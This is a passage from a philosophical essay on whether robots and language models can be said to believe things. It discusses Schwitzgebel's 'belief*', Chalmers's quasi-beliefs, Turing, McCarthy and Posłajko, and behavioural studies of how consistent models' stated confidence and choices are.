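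That reply makes this part of his case provisional, since someone may one day do for psychology what Newton did for physics. Even then, an account of the human brain would not settle whether we should say that robots or aliens have beliefs. Schwitzgebel makes this point separately in the 2026 article, and no discovery about people could undermine it, because we would still want a word that covers Trina, Jordan and a robot that behaves as they do.

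J. Robert Thompson raises a different worry about coining words such as "schmelief". In *Believe It or Not*, he argues that the reasons for adding one new belief-like state to our list would justify adding all sorts of others, and he would rather use belief and the other familiar categories. This fits Schwitzgebel's view of Trina and Jordan, since he too would use one old word for both, but it fits less well with his account of robots, which begins by introducing a new belief-like state.

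### Belief with an asterisk

Schwitzgebel thinks we can't say whether a robot fully believes anything until we know whether it has the right kind of conscious experiences, and he doubts that we will find out soon. He describes a consensus that AI systems are not yet meaningfully conscious, but he thinks it might soon break down, and that we would then go a long time without agreement. Any test for consciousness in machines rests on assumptions that supporters of rival theories can reasonably reject.

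*The case for Claude and ChatGPT having subjective experiences*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites recordings from the exposed brains of epilepsy patients as evidence that brains and language models share specific computational mechanisms. Someone who thinks only living things can have experiences could accept all that evidence without changing their mind.

People will need to tell one another how robots are likely to respond. If "believes" implied experience, anyone who said what a robot believes would be taking a side in a dispute that nobody could settle. Speakers therefore have a use for a concept, belief\*, that does not require experience. A system has a belief\* if and only if it has the right behavioural dispositions, plus cognitive dispositions that we could describe in terms of networks of behavioural ones. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) similarly argues that everyday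 practice gives some defeasible support for crediting language models with knowledge, beliefs and desires, if we understand these in metaphysically undemanding terms.

Schwitzgebel gives five conditions under which a language model might believe\* a proposition P, such as that Paris is the capital of France:

1. It would consistently output P, or something with similar content, in answer to a direct question about P.
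2. It would frequently output P, or something similar, when P is relevant to other text it is producing, for example when P supports an answer to a question about Q.
3. It would rarely output the negation of P, or text that we would naturally read as a claim of ignorance about P if a human had written it. The same goes for propositions that follow straightforwardly from P given its other beliefs\*.
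4. When P and its other beliefs\* straightforwardly imply Q, and the truth of Q matters to the text it is about to produce, it would commonly output Q or enter a state that makes it easier to output Q later.
5. These dispositions are relatively stable unless someone presents new evidence against P.

A model could meet the first condition by rote. To meet the second and fourth, it has to use the information, for instance by leaving Paris out when a user wants to tour France but avoid the capital. If it also believes\* that Paris is on the Seine, the third condition means it should rarely deny that the French capital is on the Seine. A model fails the fifth if it stops treating Paris as the capital as soon as a user insists, without evidence, that the capital is Nice.

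The third and fourth conditions refer to the model's other beliefs\*, so we can't check a single belief\* in isolation. Schwitzgebel again treats the other states as placeholders in a network. The fourth condition also refers to an internal state, but identifies it by the text it helps produce, so the condition doesn't specify how the model stores information.

Words such as "consistently" and "rarely" are vague, and Schwitzgebel regards that as an advantage because descriptions of personality are vague in the same way. In March 2025 he asked Anthropic's language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It first answered iron. It then worked out that the atomic number must be 27 and said that this was also iron, before listing element 27 as cobalt and concluding that the answer was cobalt. He judged that it probably had no belief\* on the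 matter. Newer models have since replaced it, and behavioural tests are needed to determine how well they meet the five conditions.

He does not expect any test to yield a sharp boundary. He advises attributing a belief\* when doing so is good enough for the purpose at hand. A model that is right about a drug's dose nineteen times out of twenty might count as knowing\* it for a pub quiz, but a pharmacist would want it to be right more often.

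### The pills in the drawer

Schwitzgebel thinks belief talk will be hardest to avoid with robots that move around among us. Imagine two robots that assist nurses. At pill time, one rolls straight to the second drawer on the left, where the pills are, and the other has to search the room. It is useful to say that the first knows where the pills are and the second doesn't.

Now suppose someone moves the pills while the first robot is away. We would naturally say that the robot thinks the pills are still in the drawer. Schwitzgebel takes this case from the "false belief" task in developmental psychology. Typically, a child watches a doll put a marble in a basket and leave, sees someone move the marble to a box, and then has to say where the doll will look for it. Children who say "in the basket" understand that the doll will act on what it believes, even though the belief is no longer true.

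That short sentence explains why the robot goes to the drawer at pill time, although there are no pills there. It also lets us predict what the robot will say if a colleague asks where the pills are. When it finds the drawer empty, we can expect it to say that the pills are supposed to be there and ask whether somebody has moved them. We can then expect it to search or call for help, or at least not to go to the patient without the pills. The explanation also suggests a remedy, which is to tell the robot where the pills are now.

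The pills' actual location can't explain any of this, because the robot goes to the wrong place. An engineer might explain it by finding an out-of-date entry in the robot's map of the room, but the nurse can't see the map, and another manufacturer's robot might do all the same things without one. These two robots are like Trina and Jordan. Knowing what software the robots run wouldn't help the nurse either, since two robots with identical software can differ over where the pills are if only one was there when someone moved them.

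Strictly speaking, the nurse should say that the robot thinks\* the pills are in the drawer. But the asterisk is awkward to say aloud, and Schwitzgebel expects that even people convinced that robots feel nothing will leave it out. They will use the familiar words loosely until the loose use no longer seems like an analogy or an extension and is simply what the words mean. Asking whether the robot *really* believes it will then seem like a philosopher's quibble.

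This is a forecast about the word "believe". Schwitzgebel still holds that, in today's language, such a robot would be at best an in-between case of a believer, though it would be a paradigm case of a believer\*. He puts "believe" in quotation marks in his title for this reason. People could still care and argue about whether robots are conscious, but they would need other words for that.

The prediction fits the story of lululief well, since speakers there also settle on the broader word because they often don't know which of the narrower ones applies. It fits less well with Schwitzgebel's claim that experience is central to what we want to know when we ask about beliefs. If that claim is right, the change would leave speakers with less of the information they want, because "she thinks the dungarees are hideous" would no longer imply that she feels anything when she sees them. They might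 avoid this loss by continuing to hear the word in a richer sense when it applies to people.

Convenience also may not be enough to make belief talk literal. Drivers have said for years that the satnav thinks they are in a field, and few of them would defend the remark as literally true. A nursing robot gives people much more reason to take such talk seriously, because it can answer questions about the pills and change its plans when it detects a mistake, while a satnav does little more than show the car in the wrong place. Still, we would need evidence from records of how people talk to show that a convenient expression becomes a literal one.

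Some experts have also urged people to resist describing language models in mental terms. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warned that words such as "knows", "believes" and "thinks" encourage people to see the models as more like humans than they are. If Schwitzgebel is right, people will eventually disregard such warnings because these words are convenient.

### Quasi-belief

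In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers uses a similar concept for a more modest purpose. He argues that we can understand the language models we talk to as "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief that the pills are in the drawer if an appropriate scheme for interpreting its behaviour would attribute that belief to it. Interpretationists define belief itself in exactly this way, as is clear from passages quoted in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon 2025). Chalmers notes that most philosophers reject this definition as a theory of belief, so he only stipulates it as the meaning of "quasi-belief".

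The nursing robot passes this test as well. Like belief\*, quasi-belief depends on behaviour and leaves open whether the system has real beliefs. But Chalmers doesn't predict how people will talk. The prefix "quasi-" is meant to distinguish quasi-belief from belief, whereas Schwitzgebel expects speakers to drop his asterisk.

Chalmers himself calls quasi-beliefs "cheap". A Roomba with a map quasi-believes that the flat has a certain layout and quasi-desires to cover it. Congdon, though otherwise sympathetic, thinks this makes the concept too weak to be of much interest, since even ELIZA could be said to quasi-desire to know more about the person typing. He also objects that a language model's quasi-beliefs can reverse as soon as a user tells it to play a villain. In his view, something that a single instruction can reverse is better described as a prediction about the context than as a psychological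 state.

Belief\* handles the villain case better. An instruction to play a part is not evidence against anything, so if the instruction really reverses a state, the fifth condition excludes that state. But the model might be like an actor, who can say villainous things in a part without changing his mind. To find out, we would have to check whether the model still relied on its earlier claims outside the part, for example when the user interrupted the story with a serious question.

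Chalmers thinks there are ways to find out about a machine's attitudes besides observing its behaviour. His *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes "thought logging", in which a second system would take the algorithmic facts about an AI system, perhaps with facts about its environment, and list the AI system's beliefs, desires and other attitudes over time. He observes that we have nothing like this for people and rely largely on their behaviour. If thought logging worked, a nurse could read the robot's beliefs about the pills from a screen, and would have a reason to use "believes" for what the log lists.

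### Turing and McCarthy

Alan Turing (1950) made a prediction much like Schwitzgebel's. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* begins with the question of whether machines can think. Turing refuses to answer it by examining how people commonly use the words, because that would make it a matter for a Gallup poll, which he calls absurd. He asks instead how well a machine could play one of the parts in the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players and tries to tell which is which.

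He then makes two predictions. The first is that in about fifty years a computer will play so well that an average interrogator will have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. The second is that by the end of the century the use of words and educated opinion will have changed so much that one can "speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted". He got the date wrong, at least, since Shanahan was still objecting to such talk in 2022.

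Turing would not let a poll decide whether machines think, but he was willing to predict what a poll would find. Schwitzgebel likewise separates how people will talk from what is true in today's language. Unlike Turing, he says why usage should change: people will need a short way to describe what robots are likely to do. They also differ over consciousness. Turing remarks that we can't check whether other people think, and that instead of arguing about it we have a "polite convention that everyone thinks". He hoped his critics would extend something like this to a machine that did well enough. Schwitzgebel, by contrast, expects the argument about machine consciousness to continue.

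John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, made the practical case for ascribing beliefs to machines in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). He calls it "legitimate" to ascribe a belief to a machine when doing so expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and "useful" when it helps us understand the machine's structure or behaviour, or repair or improve it.

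McCarthy asks why anyone would bother with beliefs if they had the complete program and could predict everything the machine would do from it. One reason is that we usually can't observe the program's state at a given moment, and what we do know about it may be easiest to express as beliefs and goals. Simulating the program might also be a billion times too slow, whereas someone can often predict what a belief will lead to without a computer. Beliefs can support general statements that no finite number of simulations could establish, and they are often easier to understand than the code. They may also be close to what the designer had in mind, which helps with debugging, and may be the best way to describe how one program differs from another.

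McCarthy illustrates this with his own central heating. When it was too hot upstairs, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was too cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was too cold. Neither was mistaken. The downstairs controller had tried to turn off the water, but a valve was stuck. McCarthy grants that we can understand a single thermostat perfectly well without ascribing beliefs to it. But thermostats measure and represent temperature in many ways, and "it believes the room is too cold" applies to all of them. This is essentially the argument for "lululief", with thermostats in place of Trina and Jordan.

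McCarthy valued belief talk for its usefulness, but he was not a superficialist. He wanted to match beliefs to a machine's internal states and to judge the whole set by several standards, including whether the beliefs are reasonably consistent, change sensibly as information comes in, and make sense of what the machine does given its goals. He also preferred ascriptions with fewer beliefs, so he would ascribe none to a stone. He argued that a strict behaviourist could not understand a computer without supposing that it had a memory, an arithmetic unit and other internal parts.

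The nursing robot easily meets McCarthy's standard for usefulness. Whether it meets his standard for legitimacy depends on what "she thinks the pills are in the drawer" means when said of a human nurse. If Schwitzgebel is right about belief, the sentence implies, among other things, that she would feel surprised to find the drawer empty, and we don't know whether the robot would.

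## Whether the new usage would be correct

If people in 2060 routinely say that a nursing robot believes the pills are in the drawer, one reason they could be right is that the robot has everything the word "believes" already requires today. In that case, the sentence would also be true of that robot in today's English, and anyone who now denies that such a robot could have beliefs would be mistaken.

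Another possibility is that the word "believe" will have broadened. People are right to say that diesel ferries sail from Dover, because "sail" now covers travel by ship, however the ship is powered. If "believe" changes in the same way, someone who says in 2060 that robots believe things and a sceptic who denies it today can both be right, since they mean different things by the word.

Today's concept of belief may also leave open whether it covers robots. People developed it for dealing with one another and with animals, and may never have needed to decide whether it includes such machines. If so, speakers have to decide, and others can criticise their decision as confusing or unfair, but not for getting the facts about belief wrong. Hilary Putnam (1964) held in *Robots* that questions about the minds of robots call for a decision and not a discovery.

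*Why Life is Necessary for Mind* (2010) defends the opposite view, that we can literally ascribe psychological states only to living creatures. If that is right, today's concept already excludes robots, and only a change of meaning could make the future sentence true. Schwitzgebel's alien and Block's Martians are not counterexamples to this view, because they are presumably alive.

Schwitzgebel mostly answers that the meaning of "belief" would have changed, since he thinks a robot without experience is today at best an in-between case. But he also says that the ordinary concept of belief contains conflicting strands, that philosophers can make it precise in more than one way, and that practical considerations should guide the choice. This is closer to Putnam's view, and it weakens the claim about today's language, which Schwitzgebel himself qualifies as "the language that I hope you and I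 can share".

### Posłajko's reply

Krzysztof Posłajko, a philosopher at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków, argued in his 2024 book *Unreal Beliefs* that beliefs exist but are not, in a technical sense, real. Schwitzgebel, who wrote his article as a commentary on the book, expected Posłajko to welcome the article's prediction about robots, because if belief has no nature beyond our usage, we can extend the word wherever that is convenient. But the book mentions artificial systems only in passing, so Schwitzgebel invited Posłajko to say more about them.

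In *Defending Minimal Non-Realism*, Posłajko grants that the inference looks natural but calls it too hasty. He says a superficialist would be in an extremely uncomfortable position if they could never say that a system only seems to have beliefs. He cites Dennett, who long championed artificial systems as true believers but wrote of "counterfeit people" in a 2023 essay for *The Atlantic*. Posłajko takes this to mean that Dennett refused to count current language models as true believers.

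Calling a language model a fake person doesn't imply that it has no beliefs. Something can have beliefs without being a real person, as Dennett thought a chess computer did. A superficialist who denies beliefs to a language model but grants them to a chess computer needs a reason other than predictive success, because the intentional stance successfully predicts the behavior of both.

Other philosophers can more easily find a reason to deny that robots have beliefs than superficialists can. Those who identify mental states with brain states can point out that a robot has no brain. Dualists can say that it lacks non-physical experience, and representationalists can say that it has the wrong machinery. Superficialists can appeal only to dispositions, so Posłajko proposes that a genuine believer must have, besides the dispositions that go with a particular belief, many others typical of the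 mental states with which beliefs normally interact.

Posłajko's example is a robot that is "basically a mix of a chatbot and a Roomba". It answers questions, sometimes argues for its answers, and uses its "beliefs" to pursue aims that somebody else has set. But nothing it does would justify attributing its own motives or plans to it. Posłajko thinks a superficialist could therefore tentatively doubt that it is a true believer. To qualify, a robot would have to be interpretable as an independent planner.

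Posłajko presents this as a higher bar than Schwitzgebel's. He says that for Schwitzgebel, a Roomba with a language model might deserve to be called a believer if it spoke consistently enough. That is a fair account of belief\*, but Schwitzgebel's standard for belief also includes experience, which Posłajko's proposal leaves out. A robot that made its own plans but felt nothing could therefore meet Posłajko's standard while remaining an in-between case for Schwitzgebel. Schwitzgebel's standard might also be met by a robot that felt surprise at an empty drawer but only carried out orders, though this robot might not meet Posłajko's.

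Posłajko adds that we should ask whether we ought to extend the word "belief" to robots, as well as whether we can. Since he thinks beliefs have no hidden essence, he sees room to shape the concept to our needs, and he would ask whether calling robots believers serves our social and moral aims. He doesn't say which aims, and they may conflict. Hospital staff need a quick way to say what a robot will do, and talking about its beliefs gives them one. But if they explain a wrong dose by saying the robot thought the dose was right, they may be slower to ask who configured the robot badly.

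If such considerations help determine whether robots count as believers, no test of a robot could settle the question by itself. Two societies with identical robots could reasonably differ on whether to call them believers.

### Is the condition principled?

A sceptic about machines can always add a requirement when a machine meets the previous one. One might suspect that Posłajko's condition is such a requirement, because he doesn't say how rich the set of dispositions must be and describes his remarks as preliminary. But there is good reason for part of the condition, because beliefs guide action only in combination with desires.

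A nurse who believes that the pills are in the drawer might go there to fetch them, lock the drawer, count the pills or send a colleague, depending on what she wants. A robot with one fixed task would do only one of these things. We could equally well describe it as believing that the drawer is the place to go at eight o'clock, and as having no beliefs about pills. Dennett similarly argued that a thermostat has so few connections to the world that its states can be interpreted in too many ways. So we can reasonably require a believer to be able to use the same information for different ends.

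It is harder to see why a robot must have goals of its own to have beliefs. A robot might adopt any goal that the staff give it, and use what it has learned about the pills to fetch them, hide them or draw a map of the room. Its goals would be varied, but they would all come from the staff. A human orderly who did nothing at work except follow instructions would still believe that the pills were in the drawer. People with severe apathy after a brain injury may do almost nothing unprompted, but can still tell a visitor where they keep their slippers. Independent motives seem to matter more to whether something is an agent in its own right than to whether it has beliefs.

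Posłajko also needs a superficial account of what makes a motive independent. He can't deny that a robot's motives are independent just because programmers gave it its aims, since evolution and upbringing gave people many of theirs, and a superficialist shouldn't make belief depend on hidden origins. He could say that a motive is independent if the system acts on it without prompting, weighs it against other aims and sometimes puts it ahead of instructions. These are dispositions, so researchers could test for them in experiments on choice. If a robot had them, Posłajko would presumably have to accept it as a believer, unless social or moral considerations outweighed this.

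Another question is why plans belong in the required pattern when, for example, blushing doesn't. Curry (2023), in *Why dispositionalism needs interpretivism*, argues that dispositionalists have no principled way to tell beliefs apart unless they adopt either interpretationism or a theory that is no longer superficial. The same argument seems to apply here, since a list of dispositions doesn't show which ones a believer can lack. An interpretationist can say that the required dispositions are the ones people rely on to make sense of believers. Posłajko's condition would then be correct if people ordinarily think of believers as having plans of their own, and researchers could investigate whether they do.

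### Does interpretationism attribute too much?

In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* (May 2026), Frank DeVita objects that interpretationism is far too generous. By its standard, a robot vacuum cleaner wants to survey the flat for dust, and the chess computer Deep Blue knows how to play chess, though it may only be processing data about positions. DeVita thinks words like "wants" and "knows" imply the psychology and brain states of living things, and so give a false picture of the machines.

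An interpretationist would deny that "believes" implies anything about brains, so DeVita needs a further argument. He argues that our tendency to see minds in things probably evolved to help people infer the mental states of other people, whose brains are like their own, and that it misfires when a chatbot's fluent text triggers it. This is a good reason to distrust the feeling that one is talking to somebody. It has less force against Dennett, who relies on how well the intentional stance predicts behaviour rather than on how readily people adopt it.

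DeVita's examples are also stronger objections to Dennett's version of superficialism than to Posłajko's. Posłajko can exclude both the vacuum cleaner and Deep Blue without considering their internal workings, since neither has plans beyond its task.

DeVita proposes replacing the psychological words with "cognitive graphs", diagrams of how a system gets from a query to an output. In a K-state, meant to resemble knowledge, the system checks the query against its stored information and returns a single correct answer. A B-state, the counterpart of belief, adds a degree of certainty between 0 and 1, and a D-state, the counterpart of desire, ranks the possible outputs relative to a goal. If asked what colour the sky is, a system in a K-state returns only "blue", while one in a B-state might return several shades with a probability for each.

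The new terms are less likely to mislead, because nobody will assume that a D-state involves longing. But they are no more selective than the old ones, since any search engine that ranks its results would apparently have D-states. They would also be little help to a nurse who wants to know where the robot will go when it finds the drawer empty. DeVita leaves it to experimenters to connect the graphs with real systems.

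His concern about misleading words is still one of the practical considerations that Posłajko wants us to weigh. How much it should count depends on when people are speaking. If everyone in 2060 uses "believes" without any suggestion of feeling, the word will mislead few of them about robots. The risk is greater while the meaning is changing, because some listeners will still understand the word in its older sense.

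### What speakers already mean

Whether robots could satisfy today's concept of belief depends on what that concept requires. Posłajko thinks people use superficial evidence to decide whether someone has a belief, but then infer that an internal state stores the belief and causes the person's behaviour. He thinks this inference is mistaken even when made about people. In *Posłajko on Belief Similarities and Belief Causation*, Horowitz distinguishes non-realism, the claim that beliefs are not real, from anti-realism, the further claim that they don't match the ordinary concept. Posłajko holds both.

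If Posłajko is right, people who say that a robot believes something will tend to assume wrongly that it has a certain kind of internal state, just as they do when they talk about one another. That gives no reason to exclude robots in particular. A representationalist, who thinks people do have such states, could say that the assumption is true of people and may be false of robots.

Posłajko's main evidence is how we use the word "because". He borrows an argument from Frances Egan, who compared "She quit smoking because she believed it was affecting her health" with "The fire started because the electrical system was overloaded". She saw no reason to think that "because" works differently in the two sentences. Schwitzgebel replies that a glass can break because it is fragile, and fragility is a disposition. Bantegnie also rejects Egan's argument in *Dispositionalism and Realism*. Posłajko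 quotes one of his counterexamples, that 7 is prime because it is divisible only by 1 and itself.

Posłajko answers that such explanations are more or less a priori, whereas what someone does because of a belief is contingent. That is a reasonable reply to the example of prime numbers, but it doesn't work for the glass, since a fragile glass may or may not break when someone drops it. So the word "because" seems to be weak evidence that people think of beliefs as internal causes.

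Ordinary speakers may have no theory about this, as Kalis argues in *The Folk Are Doing Fine (But the Philosophers Are in Trouble)*. She thinks they use causal words in a loose, practical way, and that the idea of beliefs as internal causes comes mainly from philosophers and scientists. She also points out that people in different cultures explain behaviour differently. According to the ethnographer Matthew Carey, people in one group of communities in the Moroccan High Atlas generally explain what someone does by his other behaviour or his appearance, such as being unshaven, and not by his beliefs or intentions.

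Kalis cites the linguist Anna Gladkova, who compares "believe that" with the Russian verb *sčitat'*, which applies to opinions someone has taken substantial time to form. A robot that has just registered where the pills are might therefore qualify for the English verb but not the Russian one. Kalis doesn't discuss robots, but her evidence suggests that Schwitzgebel's prediction may need a separate defence for each language.

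In *Rethinking Folk Realism About Beliefs*, Komorowska-Mach argues that people understand one another's minds as wholes, and that language forces them to divide this understanding into separate "beliefs" and "worries". Someone who says that branches break because it is windy doesn't suppose that windiness is an object. Similarly, she says, we can talk about the beliefs of a moth or a language model to pick out stable patterns that guide what it does, without claiming that each belief is a separate item inside it.

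On Komorowska-Mach's view, if engineers failed to find such items in a robot, that wouldn't show that its users were wrong. But she isn't a superficialist. She thinks people mean to refer to inner causes of behaviour, just as "windy" refers to the state of the weather and not just to gusts on the cheek. A large fan can produce the same gusts on a calm day. By the same reasoning, a robot might behave like a believer and still lack whatever people are trying to refer to, though she doesn't draw this conclusion herself.

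### Whether beliefs are real

Posłajko calls a category real to the extent that its members objectively resemble one another, help explain what causes what, and can be explained to some extent in more basic terms. Such a category should support surprising generalisations. Predators seem to have a lot in common besides hunting, while valves have nothing substantial in common beyond what makes them valves. He compares beliefs to heads of state. Heads of state exist, and diplomats need to recognise them, but they range from figureheads to near-dictators, so we learn little about a person from being told that they are a head of state.

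He thinks we also learn little from being told what someone believes. In an example he takes from Crispin Wright, a person who believes the sea is cold may refuse to swim or happily plunge in, depending on what they like. The core of minimal non-realism is that people can truly say the swimmer has this belief, even though those who have it don't form a natural kind.

This creates a difficulty for Schwitzgebel's prediction, which depends on belief talk being useful. But the swimmer is hard to predict because we don't know what they want, whereas we usually know what a nursing robot is trying to do because someone set its aims. Belief talk may therefore help us predict simple robots better than it helps us predict people. On Posłajko's view, the robot's lack of independent motives counts against its having beliefs, but that lack is part of what makes the talk useful.

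Schwitzgebel's realism is milder than the kind Posłajko rejects. He regards everyday categories as real enough even if they are scientifically untidy, and cites work on the category of fish as a comparison. He suspects that if he and Posłajko agreed about the ordinary concept, they would still differ mainly over his respect for everyday categories and the importance he gives to experience. The disagreement over categories makes little difference to whether robots count as believers, since someone who doesn't require believers to form a tidy natural kind has no reason to exclude robots for the sake of tidiness.

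In *Beliefs Are Real(ly for Social Animals)*, Curry argues that beliefs pass Posłajko's test if we consider how they are useful to the people who attribute them. It helped Michael Jordan to know that Bryon Russell believed himself able to guard Jordan and that Greg Ostertag did not, because Jordan could then try to get Ostertag to guard him instead. The tactic depends on Jordan being right about their beliefs. Curry compares beliefs to poisons, which have no chemical property in common but have similar effects on living things. Posłajko replies that we can also be right to call people heads of state without being able to infer much else about them.

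Curry doesn't discuss robots in this article, but his definition of belief bears on them. He holds that to believe something is to live in a pattern that fits an actual attributor's model of how somebody would act, react, think and feel if they took the world to be that way. A robot without feelings would fit such a model only in part. If people came to use a model for robots that left out feelings, a robot could fit it completely, and its beliefs would apparently be as real as ours. People could still be wrong about a particular robot, because whether it fits the model depends on its dispositions.

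In *Locating Belief on the Spectrum of Existence*, Zawidzki describes two ways in which belief could be a natural kind. The first builds on Dennett. Natural selection tends to produce well-designed creatures, whose behaviour we can predict by treating them as rational. Zawidzki says we predict chess programs in the same way, and that this works because of what their programmers did. It seems to follow that well-designed robots could belong to the same kind as people and animals. He also notes that people treat a chess program as having beliefs while they play against it, but are reluctant to say outright that AI systems have beliefs.

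He also proposes that believing something is a social role, defined by commitments that other people hold the believer to. Someone who believes that Cleveland is north of Columbus is committed to Columbus being south of Cleveland. If a man says that a team will lose and then bets on it to win, his friends can demand that he change the bet or explain himself, instead of concluding that they were wrong about his belief.

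Zawidzki doesn't apply this proposal to robots. A robot could presumably have the role if people asked it to justify what it said and expected it to correct itself. If they instead just sent it for repair whenever its words and movements conflicted, it would not have the role, however sophisticated it was. Posłajko objects that the role is too thin to be informative, because we tolerate so many exceptions in what believers do.

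Bantegnie thinks beliefs can be real even if they are dispositions, and suggests two ways to find out whether they are real. Neuroscientists could check whether the dispositions that make up a belief have the same underlying basis in all believers. Psychologists could check whether these dispositions regularly occur together, whatever underlies them.

Bantegnie presents these as tests of whether beliefs are real, not of whether robots have them. But if beliefs needed a common basis to be real, counting robots as believers would make beliefs less likely to be real, because a robot's hardware is very different from a brain. Testing whether the dispositions occur together avoids this problem, and researchers can apply that test to machines, for example by checking whether language models that meet one of Schwitzgebel's five conditions for a belief\* tend to meet the others.

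## Behavioural tests of language models

Schwitzgebel's own tests for belief\* were informal, such as his March 2025 exchange with Claude 3.7 Sonnet about manganese. GPT-4, an older model, had been more consistent about the capital of France. It disagreed when he suggested that the capital was Nice, and it proposed other destinations for a tourist who wanted to avoid Paris.

A few exchanges can't show how stable a pattern is. Researchers have since tested newer models on hundreds of cases at a time. Some check whether a model's answers stay the same under pressure, as the conditions for belief\* require. Others check whether a model's statements about a case fit its decisions about what to do.

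### One number behind sixteen answers

A doctor who thinks a patient probably has kidney disease will say so, order a test, and accept a bet at even odds that the patient has it. Someone who knew only some of these responses could guess the others. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) test whether a language model's answers are related in this way. They treat the model's degree of belief as a hidden number, z, between 0 and 1, which each answer reflects with some noise. They infer z from some of the model's answers about a case and check how well it predicts the rest.

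Nine models received 500 cases in each of three domains. In the medical domain, the model reads a patient profile from a US health survey, and the unknown is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the social domain, it reads a transcript of Werewolf, a party game in which most players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and the unknown is whether a particular player is a werewolf. In the scientific domain, it reads about two conditions in a survey experiment, and the unknown is whether the first produced a higher average result than the second.

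Each case came with sixteen separate prompts. Three asked how likely the unknown was, one as a number, one on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and one as a choice among five ranges. The other thirteen asked for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these asked for the decision alone, and twelve also told the model when to act. Of those twelve, four gave a probability threshold, four described a bet, and four gave the relative severity of the two possible mistakes.

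Smolin and Wilder matched these twelve prompts so that a consistent decision-maker would treat the three versions alike. Suppose one version has the model screen anyone whose probability of disease is at least one third. The matching bet wins 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise. In the third version, missing a case is twice as bad as screening a healthy patient.

If the model's degree of belief is 0.4, the model should screen, because 0.4 is above the threshold of one third. It should also accept the bet, which is worth 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 points on average. Comparing expected losses also favours screening, since the expected loss is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 from screening and 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 from not screening. At a belief of exactly one third, the bet breaks even and the two expected losses are equal. The other prompts used thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%, which correspond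 to winning 4, 9 and 19 points.

Real models don't switch cleanly from no to yes at the threshold. To allow for this, Smolin and Wilder use a formula for the probability that the model acts:

logit Pr(act) = α + β[logit(z) − logit(τ)]

The logit of a probability is the natural logarithm of its odds, and τ is the threshold that the prompt implies. The number α measures a general leaning towards or against acting, and β how sharply the model responds to the gap between its belief and the threshold.

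With z = 0.4 and τ = 1/3, the odds are 2/3 and 1/2, so the logits differ by ln(4/3), or about 0.29. If α = 0 and β = 1, the model acts with a probability of about 0.57, which is close to chance. If β = 5, the probability rises to about 0.81. If z falls to 0.3, just below the threshold, the probability is about 0.46 with β = 1 and 0.32 with β = 5. A model with a very large β would follow the threshold almost perfectly.

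Smolin and Wilder estimated α and β without the data from one framing of the decision, or one domain, and then used this formula to predict the responses they had left out. In their main test they estimated α and β separately for each yes-or-no prompt and omitted τ, so that the data would show the model's actual threshold.

They also limited how z could relate to the answers. A higher z always had to make acting more likely, and z had to account for any connection between the answers. Wilder explains in a blog post that some such standard is necessary because any behaviour makes sense if we can attribute strange enough beliefs and goals to whatever produces it. Dennett illustrates the same problem with his example of a lectern.

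z predicted the most capable models' answers well. Smolin and Wilder measured this mainly with concordance, how often a prediction correctly ranks two cases that received different answers. Guessing would score 0.5. Predictions for the strong models scored about 0.8 to 0.95, and those for weaker models scored far lower. The predictions for the strongest models remained accurate when the framing, the domain, or both were new.

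Asking a single question, for a numerical probability, recovered most of this information. For the best models, the answer gave over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance that the researchers got from all the other answers. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions. It should have helped if one internal quantity had governed what these models said and an unrelated one had governed what they chose.

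The weaker models were less consistent, but their behaviour still had some order. They often needed a higher degree of belief to act when the prompt described a bet than when it gave an equivalent threshold. This effect largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model that Smolin and Wilder tested for it.

These results are much better evidence of a stable pattern than a conversation about the periodic table, but they don't show that the models believe anything in Schwitzgebel's full sense. A programmer could write a risk calculator that estimates a patient's chance of kidney disease with a standard formula, reports it, and compares it with whatever threshold the user's instructions imply. A single estimate would explain all the calculator's answers, and the calculator would be more consistent than any of the models. Block's lookup-table machine could also pass the tests if it had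 suitable entries. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that they are evidence of belief.

An interpretationist such as Dennett could reply that the calculator has a very thin sort of belief, like a thermostat's, and that language models have more because they also cope with werewolves and survey experiments. This reply is reasonable, but it relies heavily on the breadth of what the models can do, so a high score for consistency in one domain is rather weak evidence of belief.

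The test also leaves out most of the effects a belief should have. If a model thinks that Jamie is a werewolf, it should become suspicious when Jamie accuses Quinn, and should reconsider who voted with Jamie the day before. The sixteen prompts all concern whether Jamie is a werewolf, so they test whether the model's answers to that question agree with one another and with its decisions, but not whether it draws the further conclusions that the conditions for belief\* require.

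### When word and deed come apart

In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) found much less agreement between statements and choices in some earlier models. They tested seven, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They measured each model's confidence about questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether a leading AI company would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. They then showed the model the market's probability and asked it to bet from a stake of $100 in line with its beliefs.

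A model that gives an event a 70% chance should bet on it if the market's probability is 50%. No model bet on the side that fitted its measured confidence more than 79% of the time in any version of the experiment, and the GPT models bet on the other side more often than not. GPT-4o had bet perfectly on a fair coin in a warm-up, so poor arithmetic doesn't explain this. The models weren't betting at random either, since they mostly bet on the same side when Pal and colleagues changed the goal from maximising money to maximising its logarithm, which rewards caution.

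The market price complicates the result because it is itself evidence about the event. A forecaster who starts at 70% and then sees a market price of 30% might sensibly come down to 50%. That is still above the market price, so the forecaster should bet on the event, but less heavily. To explain bets on the opposite side, we would have to suppose that the models dropped their own estimates altogether or followed some other rule, such as backing the market's favourite. Either way, their stated confidence was a poor guide to how they would bet.

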